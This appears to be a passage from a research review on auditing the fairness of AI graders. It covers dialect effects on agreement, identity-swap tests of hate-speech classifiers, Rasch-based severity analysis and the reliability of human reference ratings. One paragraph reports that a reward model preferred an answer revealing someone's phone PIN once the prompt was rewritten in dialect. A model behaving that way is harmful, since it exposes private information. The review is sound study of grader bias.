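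Huang and Wilson (2025) compared GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 with PEG, an older scoring program that measures features of the text, on 541 essays by American third and fourth graders. The language models had smaller disparities than PEG for children who were still learning English, but the disparities persisted. More context and worked examples in the prompt brought the models' overall agreement with people close to PEG's. The choice between PEG and a language model could therefore matter to English learners even when overall agreement is similar.

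Most research on essay scoring doesn't examine groups this way. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of 65 studies, found generally moderate to good agreement. Its main statistic, quadratic weighted kappa, is the most common in the field. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. Like ordinary kappa, it tends to be lower for a group whose essays are all of similar quality.

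Group comparisons are lacking partly because demographic data are missing. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* proposes that an AI score should be accurate enough for every relevant group, about equally accurate for all groups, and not systematically higher or lower than human scores for any group. The paper does not include the usual fairness analysis because its dataset had no demographic information.

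Even a well-measured gap may not apply to another grader or school. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* found that agreement was specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. The result for Asian American students comes from one model scoring one collection of essays, so a school using a different model would have to measure the gap for that model.

### Is agreement lower for texts in a dialect?

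No study seems to have had people rate both texts by dialect speakers and texts in the standard language, then compared how well an AI grader agreed with people on the two sets. Two studies come close, but both used software to rewrite standard texts in a dialect and kept the original labels.

Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, took English statements that people had rated for toxicity and converted them into 60 varieties of ten languages or language groups, mostly by machine translation and rule-based rewriting. They then had three small models rate the results. The models matched the human labels only about 49% of the time on average. All three did best on standard English, and their agreement with the human labels was an average of 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points lower on the ten English dialects, depending on the model. Some differences in other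 languages were larger, such as an average of 12.5 points for one model on Finnish dialects.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, which score chatbot answers so that developers can train chatbots to give better ones. The researchers took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used grammar and spelling rules to rewrite them in African American Vernacular English. All 17 models then chose the better answer less often. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One model originally preferred a refusal to reveal someone's phone PIN, but preferred the answer that revealed it once the text was in dialect.

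These drops are fairly consistent, but the dialect may not be the only cause. When dialect speakers checked the spelling rules on social media posts, they rated the rewritten posts 4.69 out of 5 for keeping their meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. Mire and colleagues also found that all 17 models gave the machine-rewritten dialect lower raw scores than the original text. But when people had written both versions, 11 of the 17 scored the dialect version slightly higher on average. The models may therefore have reacted partly to awkward rewriting, which would also make them worse at choosing between answers.

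The original labels are another problem. Some of the labels for the reward models came from an assumption that a stronger chatbot had given the better answer, not from people. Even a human label applies only to the text that the person read, so if people find a rewritten sentence more or less hostile than the original, a grader whose rating reflects the change is marked wrong.

Studies of dialect bias without human ratings can't show whether models agree with people equally well across dialects. For example, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ratings of the same message in two dialects, but did not compare them with human ratings. A direct test would need people who know the dialect to label texts that its speakers actually wrote, with enough labels per text to measure how well those people agree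 with each other.

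## Does a grader apply the same standard when only the group changes?

Texts about different groups also differ in other ways, so a gap in agreement can come from the texts as well as from the grader. In Wang and Song's study of hate speech, the grader GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people, but no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people were on reclaimed slurs, insults that members of a group have adopted for themselves. The test set contains reclaimed slurs for only some groups, so a grader that mishandles them will look biased against those groups even if it treats every other kind of sentence the same way across groups.

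Two studies from 2026 try to separate the grader's behaviour from the differences between texts. Wang and Song kept the sentence the same and changed only the group. Sachdeva and Boudol used real comments and adjusted for human ratings of how hateful each one was.

### Swapping the group in 421 sentences

The sentences come from *HateCheck*, a public test set by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020). Many of its 3,728 short English texts were made by filling templates such as "I hate [group]" with women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators checked each text, and their agreement was 0.93 on a version of kappa for several raters. If fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the text and everything else from the same template, so that each group had the same number of hateful sentences.

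One of the classifiers that Röttger and colleagues tested got 35% of the template sentences about women right, compared with 69–74% for each of the other six groups. Google's Perspective, a commercial toxicity classifier, got about 80% right for all seven.

Wang and Song repeated the comparison in September 2026 with four current language models from Chinese companies. They used the 421 templates that have a version for every group, of which 325 are hateful and 96 are not. Their measure is excess error:

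excess error for group g = average over templates of (error on g's version − mean error on the other six versions)

The error is 1 if the grader's label is wrong and 0 if it is right. For one hateful template, such as "I really can't stand [group] like you", the possible contributions include these:

| Versions the grader misses | Women | Immigrants | Each of the other five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
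| Women only | +1 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Women and immigrants | +0.83 | +0.83 | −0.33 |
| All seven | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions always sum to zero across the seven groups, so excess error only shows how a grader does on one group relative to the others. A grader that missed every hateful sentence about every group would have no excess error for any of them.

The table below gives each grader's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on all of HateCheck, and its excess misses on hateful sentences about women. The last column comes from a second run with a definition of hate speech in the prompt.

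| Grader | Balanced accuracy | Excess misses for women, in points (95% interval) | With a definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 2.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | 1.5 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 6.7 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | not given |

Balanced accuracy does not show the gap between groups. DeepSeek has the highest score and the second-largest gap, while MiniMax has the lowest score and no clear gap. Hy4's 8.3-point gap amounts to about 27 extra misses. HateCheck has 2,563 hateful texts in all, so those misses lower sensitivity by about one point and balanced accuracy by half a point.

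Hy4 also missed hateful sentences about immigrants more often than average, by 2.9 points. Changing the group changed Hy4's label on 10.5% of the hateful templates, or about 34. Hy4 missed the version about women in 30 of these and the version about immigrants in 15, so it must have missed both in at least 11. Wang and Song's own counts therefore contradict their statement that whenever Hy4 missed a sentence about women, it recognised the same sentence about any other group.

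The intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the templates as independent. Some templates are misspelt copies of others, and Hy4 tended to miss both the original and the copy (its errors on such pairs had a correlation of 0.55). With wider intervals, Hy4's gap would still be distinguishable from zero, but GLM's 1.6-point gap, which comes from about five sentences, might not be. Women already stood out in the 2020 results, so the gap for women isn't just the largest of many comparisons.

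### The reasons the graders gave

Wang and Song also asked for a short reason with every label. Hy4 labeled "I really can't stand women like you" as not hateful, with the reason that it expressed "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". It labeled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech, citing "strong aversion toward transgender individuals as a group".

A keyword search found this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women. In each of the 22, Hy4 described that version as personal or as not attacking a group, but cited a protected group when it flagged another version. The search found it in 9 of 16 templates for DeepSeek and 4 of 6 for GLM.

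These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because a grader that has just called a sentence harmless will usually explain why it isn't an attack on a group, whichever group the sentence names. Hy4 did so in 60% of its misses about immigrants, not far below the 73% for women. The keyword list also counts "toward a specific woman" as personal but has no equivalent entry for a Muslim or an immigrant.

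The graders didn't apply their explanation elsewhere, which is a better reason to doubt it. HateCheck labels abuse of an individual as non-hateful unless it attacks the person as a member of a protected group. All four graders were often stricter and flagged sentences such as "She should be killed." Of the 26 texts that all four got wrong, 24 were personal abuse or attacks on unprotected targets. Yet GLM excused a threat to murder "that woman" as exaggerated frustration with one person, and flagged the same threat against "that trans person".

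### Why a definition didn't close the gap

The graders may have missed more hate speech against women because the prompt didn't specify that HateCheck counts women as a protected group. Wang and Song tested this by adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt, which lists sex and gender identity among the protected characteristics. Hy4's excess misses for women fell by 1.5 points and DeepSeek's by 1.8, but neither change was statistically significant. The intervals for these changes are wide enough to include a fall of up to 3.7 points for Hy4 and 4.1 for DeepSeek, which would be nearly all of DeepSeek's gap. The definition didn't remove Hy4's gap, but it may have helped somewhat.

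The definition also mentions national or ethnic origin but not immigration status, which led Hy4 to miss 13 sentences about immigrants that it had caught before. Hy4 wrote that immigrants were not on the list. Its excess error for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Because excess error is relative, these new misses also account for roughly 0.7 points of the 1.5-point fall in excess error for women.

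Anyone writing a grader's rubric should therefore check its list of groups against the groups in the data. Sending low-confidence labels to a person wouldn't fix the gap for women either, since the graders' average confidence when they were wrong didn't differ systematically between groups.

### What happened to the false alarms

Most of the gaps in false alarms nearly disappeared once every group had the same sentences. GLM's gap for Black people shrank by about half, to 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. This gap amounts to three or four sentences out of 96, too few to tell whether GLM has a lower threshold for statements about Black people.

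The control only explains where the false alarms came from. GLM still flags reclaimed slurs, so a platform that used it would delete harmless posts by the people who use them. An identity-swap test can't measure this, because reclaimed slurs don't have equivalents for every other group. Neither do misogynistic tropes, which Röttger and colleagues suggest adding to future tests.

### Do the swapped sentences deserve the same label?

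An identity-swap test assumes that the correct label stays the same when the group changes. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) calls the exceptions asymmetric counterfactuals. For example, a harmless comment that mentions "black power" may become toxic if it mentions "white power" instead.

HateCheck's annotators removed the obvious exceptions, but there may still be good reason to read some of the remaining sentences differently when the group changes. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the group. Someone who hears "I can't stand women like you" might reasonably suspect a personal quarrel, and be less likely to if the sentence were about Muslims. But ambiguity can't explain every miss, because Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general. HateCheck's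 labels show whether each hateful text attacks a group or individuals. Comparing the excess misses for these two kinds of text would show how much of the gap comes from ambiguous wording, but Wang and Song don't report that comparison.

The more groups a test includes, the harder it is to assume that they should all get the same score. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) combined hateful phrases with 125 groups to make 958,500 sentences, then scored them with seven systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. Average scores ranged from 0.50 for interest groups such as animal rights activists to 0.82 for groups defined by sexual orientation. But the list also includes slurs and white nationalists, and the study had no human labels to show which differences were justified.

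The study shows that a grader can use one cut-off for everyone and still apply different standards to different groups. Mistral's moderation service flagged any text that scored above about 0.63, whatever the group, but it scored the same sentence differently depending on which group the sentence named. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the cut-off for "hate speech" also varied by group.

Template sentences are also much simpler than real posts. Those in HateCheck average about nine words and have no conversation around them. Hy4's 8.3 points of excess misses therefore don't mean that it would miss an extra 8.3% of the misogyny on a real platform.

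### Adjusting for the differences between real comments

Sachdeva and Boudol worked with real comments, so they could not simply swap one group for another. Their data come from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues introduced in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020). It contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, rated by 11,143 American crowd workers. The workers answered ten questions about each comment, from whether it was respectful to whether it called for genocide. Each worker rated only 26 comments, but the batches overlapped, so researchers can distinguish a severe rater from one who happened to get mild comments.

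The analysis has two stages. Sachdeva and Boudol first used the human ratings alone to estimate how hateful each comment is and how hard each question is to endorse. They then fixed those values and fitted this model to the ratings from nine language models:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ − β

P(k) is the probability that the grader chooses answer k, such as "strongly agree", and P(k − 1) is the probability of the next less hateful answer, such as "agree". The first four terms come from the Rasch model introduced earlier: the comment's hatefulness (θ), the question's difficulty (δ), the grader's overall severity (α) and the threshold between the two answers (τ). The new term, β, is the extra severity the grader applies to comments about one group. Testing whether β differs from zero is called differential rater functioning analysis. Education researchers can use the same method to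 check whether an examiner marks some groups of candidates more strictly than others.

Suppose a grader has a β of 0.35 for comments about gay people. Its odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers are then the odds expected from its overall severity, divided by exp(0.35), or 1.42. This lowers a 50% chance of choosing the more hateful answer to 41%, but a 99% chance only to 98.6%.

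So a shift in severity matters most for borderline comments. Most HateCheck sentences are blatant, and an identity-swap test on them could easily miss a shift of this size.

### Which groups had different thresholds

The group comparison used 5,990 comments. Each had at least four human raters, at least 75% of whom agreed on which group the comment targeted. Nine graders and 14 groups gave 126 values of β, and 82 differed significantly from zero. Chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% level.

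- **Muslims.** All nine graders had a lower threshold for comments targeting Muslims, so they rated them as hateful more readily than expected.
- **Jewish people.** Most of the graders had a lower threshold here too.
- **Gay people.** Thresholds were generally higher, so the graders rated these comments as hateful less readily than expected.
- **Black people.** The more capable models generally had higher thresholds, while the less capable ones all had lower thresholds.

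"Expected" here means relative to the grader's own overall severity. All nine graders were less severe than the median human, so a grader with a raised threshold for comments about gay people may still flag those comments more readily than most people would.

None of the patterns that Sachdeva and Boudol highlight involves women. This doesn't contradict the identity-swap result, because none of the four graders in that study was among these nine.

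### Significant is not the same as large

With this many ratings, very small differences become statistically significant. The tests for individual groups had between 529 and 7,959 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of ratings in each test. If every rating were an evenly balanced choice between two answers, 8,000 ratings would give β a standard error of about 0.022. A β of 0.044 would then be significant, even though it would change a 50% probability by only about one percentage point.

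*An Adjustment for Sample Size in DIF Analysis* sets out a convention from educational testing for judging how much harder a test question is for one group of students than another. Differences below 0.43 on the log-odds scale (an odds ratio of 1.54) count as negligible, and those of 0.64 (an odds ratio of 1.90) or more count as moderate to large. These limits were not designed for hate speech, but counting how many of the 82 terms exceed them would be more informative than counting how many are statistically significant.

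The effect of question order offers another comparison. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the survey so that it began with genocide and ended with sentiment, most graders became more severe. The change was significant for four: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5. Their odds ratios ranged from 1.31 for MiniMax to 1.84 for GPT-OSS, or 0.27 to 0.61 on the scale of β. Asking MiniMax one question at a time made it less severe by 0.63.

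An auditor should be cautious about treating a grader's β for a group as stable if it is smaller than the effect of reordering the questions. The study doesn't report β under the reversed order. If the new order made a grader more severe by the same amount for every group, the differences between groups would remain, but nobody has checked whether it does.

The questions could also distort β because the graders were not equally strict on all of them. Compared with their overall severity, they were generally stricter on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, and readier to say yes to the question about hate speech. For an extremely hateful comment, almost everyone gives the top answer to the easier questions, so only the hardest ones provide much information about the grader. Groups that attract more extreme comments could therefore seem to have a higher threshold just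 because the graders are strict on those questions. The model with β has no term for this, but adding one would be a simple check.

### A different standard is not the same as random error

β measures severity and not noise, so a grader could have a β of zero for every group and still be much noisier on comments about one of them. Kennedy and colleagues make a similar distinction for people: two raters with very different severities should give different ratings to the same comment, and raters can also agree reliably on a biased assessment. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) likewise treats a rater's Rasch score as a tendency to apply the hate label and not as a measure of skill.

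An auditor can measure a stable shift and correct the scores for it, but noise requires more ratings per text or a better grader. Neither study can compare noise between groups, because each grader rated each text only once under each prompt. However, Hy4 tends to miss both a sentence and its misspelt copy, which suggests that its gap for women is mostly a shift.

### People set the scale

An identity-swap test compares the grader's label for one group with its labels for the others, while the Rasch analysis compares its ratings with human ratings. If a grader copied people's double standards exactly, β would therefore be zero. The identity-swap test would detect those double standards, provided the sentences were equivalent.

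This matters for the most consistent result, the lower threshold for comments about Muslims. All nine values of β depend on the same human scores, so the agreement between the nine graders doesn't count as nine independent pieces of evidence. If the crowd workers were unusually lenient towards comments attacking Muslims, their scores for those comments would be too low, and every grader would seem to flag them too readily.

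Human raters' severity in this corpus varies with the target group. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) estimated each worker's severity separately for comments targeting Black people and comments targeting white people. For the median Black worker, the odds of giving a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high when the comment targeted Black people as when it targeted white people, after adjusting for how hateful the comment was. For the median white worker, the ratio was 0.97. A grader's β for comments targeting Black people therefore depends partly on how many of the human raters were Black.

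## Can human ratings serve as the yardstick for every group?

Agreement with human raters is a fair test of an AI grader only if the human ratings are equally good for every group of texts, and they may not be. Raters may be less consistent on one group's texts, which lowers the grader's agreement with them even if it grades both groups equally well. Raters who agree with each other may still share a bias, and a different set of raters might give quite different ratings.

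### Inconsistent ratings lower agreement

A formula usually credited to the psychologist Charles Spearman shows how much random noise lowers a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(grader reliability × human reliability)

The true correlation is the correlation we would see if neither the grader nor the human raters made random errors. The ICC estimates reliability. Suppose a grader always gives the same text the same score, so its reliability is 1. Suppose also that its true correlation with human raters is 0.9 in each of two groups of texts.

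| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Human reliability | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Highest possible correlation | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Observed correlation | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The grader is equally good on both groups, so the whole gap comes from the human raters. The highest possible correlation between the grader's scores and the human ratings is the square root of the human ratings' reliability, which is the strictest version of the human ceiling.

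Averaging more raters' scores raises the ceiling. If one rater has a reliability of R, the average of k raters has a reliability of kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). With R at 0.5, one rater gives a ceiling of 0.71 and five give 0.91. An auditor who collected five ratings per text about one group and one per text about another would therefore create a gap between the groups that does not come from the grader.

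Rater agreement also depends on the content of the texts. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* found that raters' average disagreement was 0.30 on posts that mentioned a social group, compared with 0.13 on other posts. Among hateful posts, however, raters agreed more when a group was mentioned. A group that people mostly mention in harmless or ambiguous posts could therefore have a lower ceiling on agreement than a group that attracts open abuse.

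A typical person may not reach a ceiling of 0.89. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) gives an extreme example from tests of spoken English. The average fluency rating of 80 people had a reliability of 0.979, so a perfect grader could reach a correlation of 0.99 with that average, but a single trained rater reached only about 0.62. A grader at 0.65 would be far below the ceiling but slightly better than one rater. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates both limits, which is good practice because one shows how far a grader is from the best possible score and the other shows how it compares with one person.

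### When to divide by the ceiling

Dividing each observed correlation by its ceiling corrects for noise in the human ratings. In the example, 0.80 / 0.89 and 0.64 / 0.71 both give 0.90, and the false gap disappears. This works if the raters' errors are random and the auditor has measured reliability separately for each group, with enough ratings to measure it well.

With few ratings, the correction can add more error than it removes. If an auditor estimated group B's reliability at 0.4 when it was really 0.5, the corrected correlation would be just over 1, which is impossible. The correction also treats every disagreement between raters as noise. If Black and white raters read a reclaimed slur differently, the correction would hide a real difference of opinion.

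The correction sometimes makes almost no difference. The average rating in Tiwari's study had a reliability of 0.996, so dividing by the ceiling raises LLaMA-3-8B's correlation with that rating from 0.275 to 0.276.

Even if nobody has measured human reliability, a second grader's results can show how large the correction could be. Llama 3.1 405B's correlation with human ratings on OpenAI's Hispanic–white pairs is 0.69, so the ceiling set by human reliability is at least 0.69, leaving aside sampling error. The correction could therefore raise GPT-4o's 0.34 to 0.49 at most.

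### Pooled labels can flatter a grader

Many validations measure how well a grader agrees with the average or median of several raters, then compare that with how well two individual raters agree. This favours the grader, because an average is less noisy than one person's rating. Suppose any two raters correlate at 0.5. Another equally reliable rater would correlate with the average of six raters at about 0.65. A grader that also scored 0.65 would seem better than a human rater when it was only as good as one.

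The false lead is largest where people disagree most. If two raters correlated at 0.8, an extra person would reach about 0.88 against the average of six, a lead of 0.08 instead of 0.15. An auditor who made this comparison separately for each group could conclude that the grader outperforms human raters most on the texts they find hardest.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem on texts about software. In one test, six people rated 400 descriptions of code changes for how well they explained the reason for the change. On the 200 that divided the raters most, GPT-4 agreed with the median rating at 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, while the raters agreed with each other at 0.40. When the researchers compared each rater with the median of the other five, agreement among the humans rose to 0.57. GPT-4's lead fell from 0.24 to 0.06 and was no longer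 statistically significant.

Selecting disputed texts creates a further bias. When texts count as disputed because their raters disagreed, the selection itself makes those raters look bad, but not a grader whose scores played no part in it. On disputed summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo led people by 0.43. He et al. then put a human rater in the grader's place and used only the other two raters' scores to decide which summaries were disputed. This human rater led by 0.48 for one programming language and 0.39 for the other, more than GPT-4-turbo did in the same test.

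Across all the texts, the graders from the original studies scored below the matched human figure, and newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better. The study doesn't compare demographic groups, but an auditor can use its method to do so by leaving out one rater at a time and measuring how well that person agrees with the rest, separately for each group of texts.

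### One grader and two panels

Even a reliable panel may not measure what the auditor wants to know. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had each rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Scores from Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd workers'.

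Each crowd worker's ratings correlated with the average of the other four at 0.61 to 0.63, so the workers were not answering at random. The reliability of their average was about as high as the experts', so dividing by the ceiling would change very little. For coherence, it would raise the correlation from 0.57 to 0.64 for the experts and leave it at 0.03 for the crowd.

The grader doesn't seem to be at fault either, since the experts' ratings predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the grader did. Larger versions of the model agreed more with the experts, but agreement with the crowd stayed near zero at every size. The crowd's ratings depended partly on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which program wrote it, whereas the experts distinguished between the programs.

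It isn't clear why the panels differed. Expertise may not be the whole explanation, because the experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's scores before the second, while the crowd workers rated once and alone. The result also comes from a single dataset, and few datasets include separate ratings of the same texts from two panels. But it shows how badly a group comparison could go wrong if different kinds of raters had labelled each group's texts. If specialists labelled the posts about one religion and crowd workers labelled the posts about another, a gap between the two groups could come entirely from the panels.

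### Do graders agree less with some groups of raters?

Several studies have tested whether AI graders agree better with white raters than with Black raters, or with men than with women. They compare groups of raters rather than groups of texts.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) tested three models on four sets of texts that people had rated for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness (*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*). The estimated chance that a model agreed with a rater was between 0.46 and 0.55 for every group, and the favoured group varied by dataset. Disagreement among the raters predicted the models' agreement with them far better than race, gender or education did. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern.

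In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025) analysed about 220,000 ratings from five datasets and also found that the difficulty of the text mattered more than who rated it. Gender, ethnicity and dataset together explained little of the variation in agreement (a pseudo-R² of 0.015). Adding difficulty, the rater's sensitivity to offence and similar factors raised this to 0.213. Less reassuringly, the models' labels correlated less with Black raters' average labels than with white raters' in all five datasets.

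Both studies measured a text's difficulty by how much its raters disagreed. Difficulty therefore matters partly by definition, because a grader that gives a text one label can't match all of its raters when they gave different ones. This measure could also hide a demographic effect, because a post that offends most Black raters and few white raters would count as "difficult". That doesn't seem to have happened here, since the estimated difference between Black and white raters grew when Alipour and colleagues added the other factors.

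The studies' results differ even on a dataset they share, the NLPositionality posts. Brown and colleagues found that models agreed less often with white raters than with everyone else. Alipour and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini correlated at 0.66 with white raters, 0.65 with Asian raters and 0.41 with Black raters. Brown and colleagues had combined all non-white raters, so low agreement with Black raters could have gone unnoticed if agreement with a larger group was higher. They also counted matching labels instead of calculating correlations, and the two studies worded their questions to the models differently.

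Part of the gap between 0.66 and 0.41 may come from the ceiling. Black people make up 4–13% of the raters in four of the five datasets, so their average label for a post often depends on few people. Suppose each post had five white raters and one Black rater, all with a reliability of 0.5. A grader that agreed equally well with both groups would correlate at 0.66 with the white average and 0.51 with the single Black rater. The regression avoids this problem by using individual ratings, and it gives a much smaller difference. After adjusting for the other factors, the coefficient implies that a model that matches a white rater 60% of the time would match a Black rater about 57% of the time.

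Newer models still match some raters better than others. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) used GPT-5.2 to estimate how offensive different age groups found a set of comments. Without worked examples in the prompt, its estimate was off by 28 percentage points for raters over 50 and by 14 for those under 35.

They then looked for differences in three more datasets, on irony, sarcasm and hate speech about Brexit, with GPT-OSS 120B as the grader. None of 21 tests was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest gap was on sarcasm, where the model's labels differed from those of Black raters 38% of the time, compared with 23–30% for other ethnic groups.

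Although this gap is not statistically significant, the tests can't rule out a difference large enough to matter. Black raters gave only about 115 of the 999 sarcasm ratings, an estimate based on how often random sampling picked them. If their true difference from everyone else were ten percentage points, a test with so few of their ratings would reach the corrected significance threshold only about one time in six.

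### Twelve raters and three scales

A gap between groups of raters can also depend on the scale they use. Li and colleagues had six female and six male graduate students score the same 150 texts on three scales, and compared each group's average with the average of six AI graders.

| Scale | ICC with men | ICC with women | Average error, men | Average error, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.839 | 0.831 | 0.122 | 0.116 |
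| 0–10 | 0.751 | 0.805 | 0.141 | 0.123 |
| 0–100 | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.123 | 0.119 |

The ICC is higher for men on two of the scales and for women on the third, while the average error (as a share of the scale) is lower for women on all three. Most of these differences are tiny, and 12 people can't represent men and women in general.

The gap on the 0–10 scale is larger, but the men were also less consistent with one another there, with an ICC of 0.836 compared with 0.932 among the women. Applying Spearman's formula to these figures, the men's lower consistency alone would reduce an agreement of 0.805 to about 0.76, close to the 0.751 that Li and colleagues observed. (This is only approximate, because the formula is for correlations.)

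### Can a grader stand in for the missing raters?

If a dataset has too few raters from some group, it is tempting to tell a language model to answer as a member of that group would. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 open models on offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. They compared each model's predicted spread of ratings from 1 to 5 with the real spread in each group:

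similarity = 1 − (average distance the ratings would have to move) / 4

A similarity of 1 means that the two spreads of ratings are identical. The models people normally use as graders are trained to follow instructions. When the prompt included no profile, such models were closer to white raters than to Black raters, with an average difference in similarity of 0.047. That is equivalent to moving about 19% of the ratings by one point.

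Telling these models to answer as a Black rater reduced their similarity to real Black raters by 0.033 on average, and by 0.074 on offensiveness. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but a Black profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings hardly differed from the average, yet a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The models' ratings seem to reflect an assumption that these groups take offence more easily.

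*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) earlier compared smaller models given such profiles with real raters of hate speech. The models' biases differed significantly from those of the people they were imitating, so a prompted profile is a poor substitute for ratings from the group itself.

### When the human labels are biased

Random noise in human ratings makes a good grader look worse than it is. A bias that most raters share can do more harm, because it can make a biased grader look perfect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts in African American Vernacular English are harmful. The human raters flag all 100, but they also flag 90 harmless posts because they misread the dialect. One grader copies the raters exactly, and another labels every post correctly.

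| | Grader that copies the raters | Grader that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged | 190 | 100 |
| Agreement with the raters | 100% | 91% |
| Cohen's kappa | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 90 | 0 |

If the raters labelled posts in standard English correctly, both graders could have a kappa of 1 on those posts. A test for equal agreement would then pass the grader that silences dialect speakers and fail the fair one. The human ceiling would not reveal the problem, because raters who all make the same mistake agree with each other perfectly.

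Research suggests that human labels can be biased against some groups. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes the best-known study, in which Sap and colleagues (2019) found that labels in widely used hate speech datasets were associated with features of African American English. Classifiers trained on the data were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in the dialect or by people who identified as African American. Raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in, so the same words got different labels depending on what raters knew about the writer. This doesn't prove that the second set of labels was right, because some raters may have become reluctant to flag anything in the dialect.

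In a 2022 follow-up, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A panel with many such raters would flag too many texts by Black people and too few anti-Black texts.

Current language models may have a similar bias. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the same messages in standard English and in African American Vernacular English. Eighteen called the dialect version toxic more often, and the average increase across all 19 was nine percentage points. All 19 were less likely to describe dialect texts as professional in tone, by 77 points on average. The toxicity result comes from 20 pairs of messages that Törnberg constructed from a list of dialect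 features, so the difference may be smaller in posts that dialect speakers actually wrote.

Törnberg argues that comparing a model with a small sample of human labels is unlikely to reveal dialect bias. A small sample may contain hardly any dialect texts, and even a large one wouldn't help if the human raters had the same bias. His experiment avoided this problem by comparing the models' labels for two versions of the same text, as an identity-swap test does.

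### Which ratings should an auditor use?

One answer is to take the majority label. This removes much of the random noise and simplifies the calculations by giving every text a single label. But when minority raters disagree with the others, they are usually outvoted. About 9% of the raters in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus are Black. If three raters randomly chosen from that pool labelled each post, Black raters would be the majority on only about 2% of posts. A majority label is reasonable for texts that divide raters at random, but not for slurs, dialect or jokes about a group, where its members may know something that other raters don't.

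Another option is to keep a separate reference for each group of raters. The auditor can then report, for example, that on posts about Islam the grader agrees with white raters but not with Muslim raters. This is more informative, but each reference depends on fewer people, so the ceiling on agreement is lower and the auditor has to recruit enough raters from each group.

Using a separate reference for each group also treats the group as if it had one opinion. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, argues that comparing insiders with outsiders hides differences within a community. Even with separate references, someone has to decide whether a platform should follow Muslim raters, white raters or some combination when they disagree.

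The remaining option is to have experts apply a written definition. This suits an audit of whether a grader enforces a particular policy, because a rating that misapplies the policy is then an error rather than a difference of opinion. Trained raters also tend to be more consistent. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) found lower agreement among crowd workers than among experts. But training doesn't remove all ambiguity. When raters in that study had to identify targets outside the main categories, kappa was between 0.11 and 0.26 in every comparison.

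A definition can also bias every label. For example, experts who followed HateCheck's definition literally would have made the same mistake about immigrants as Hy4 and agreed with the grader.

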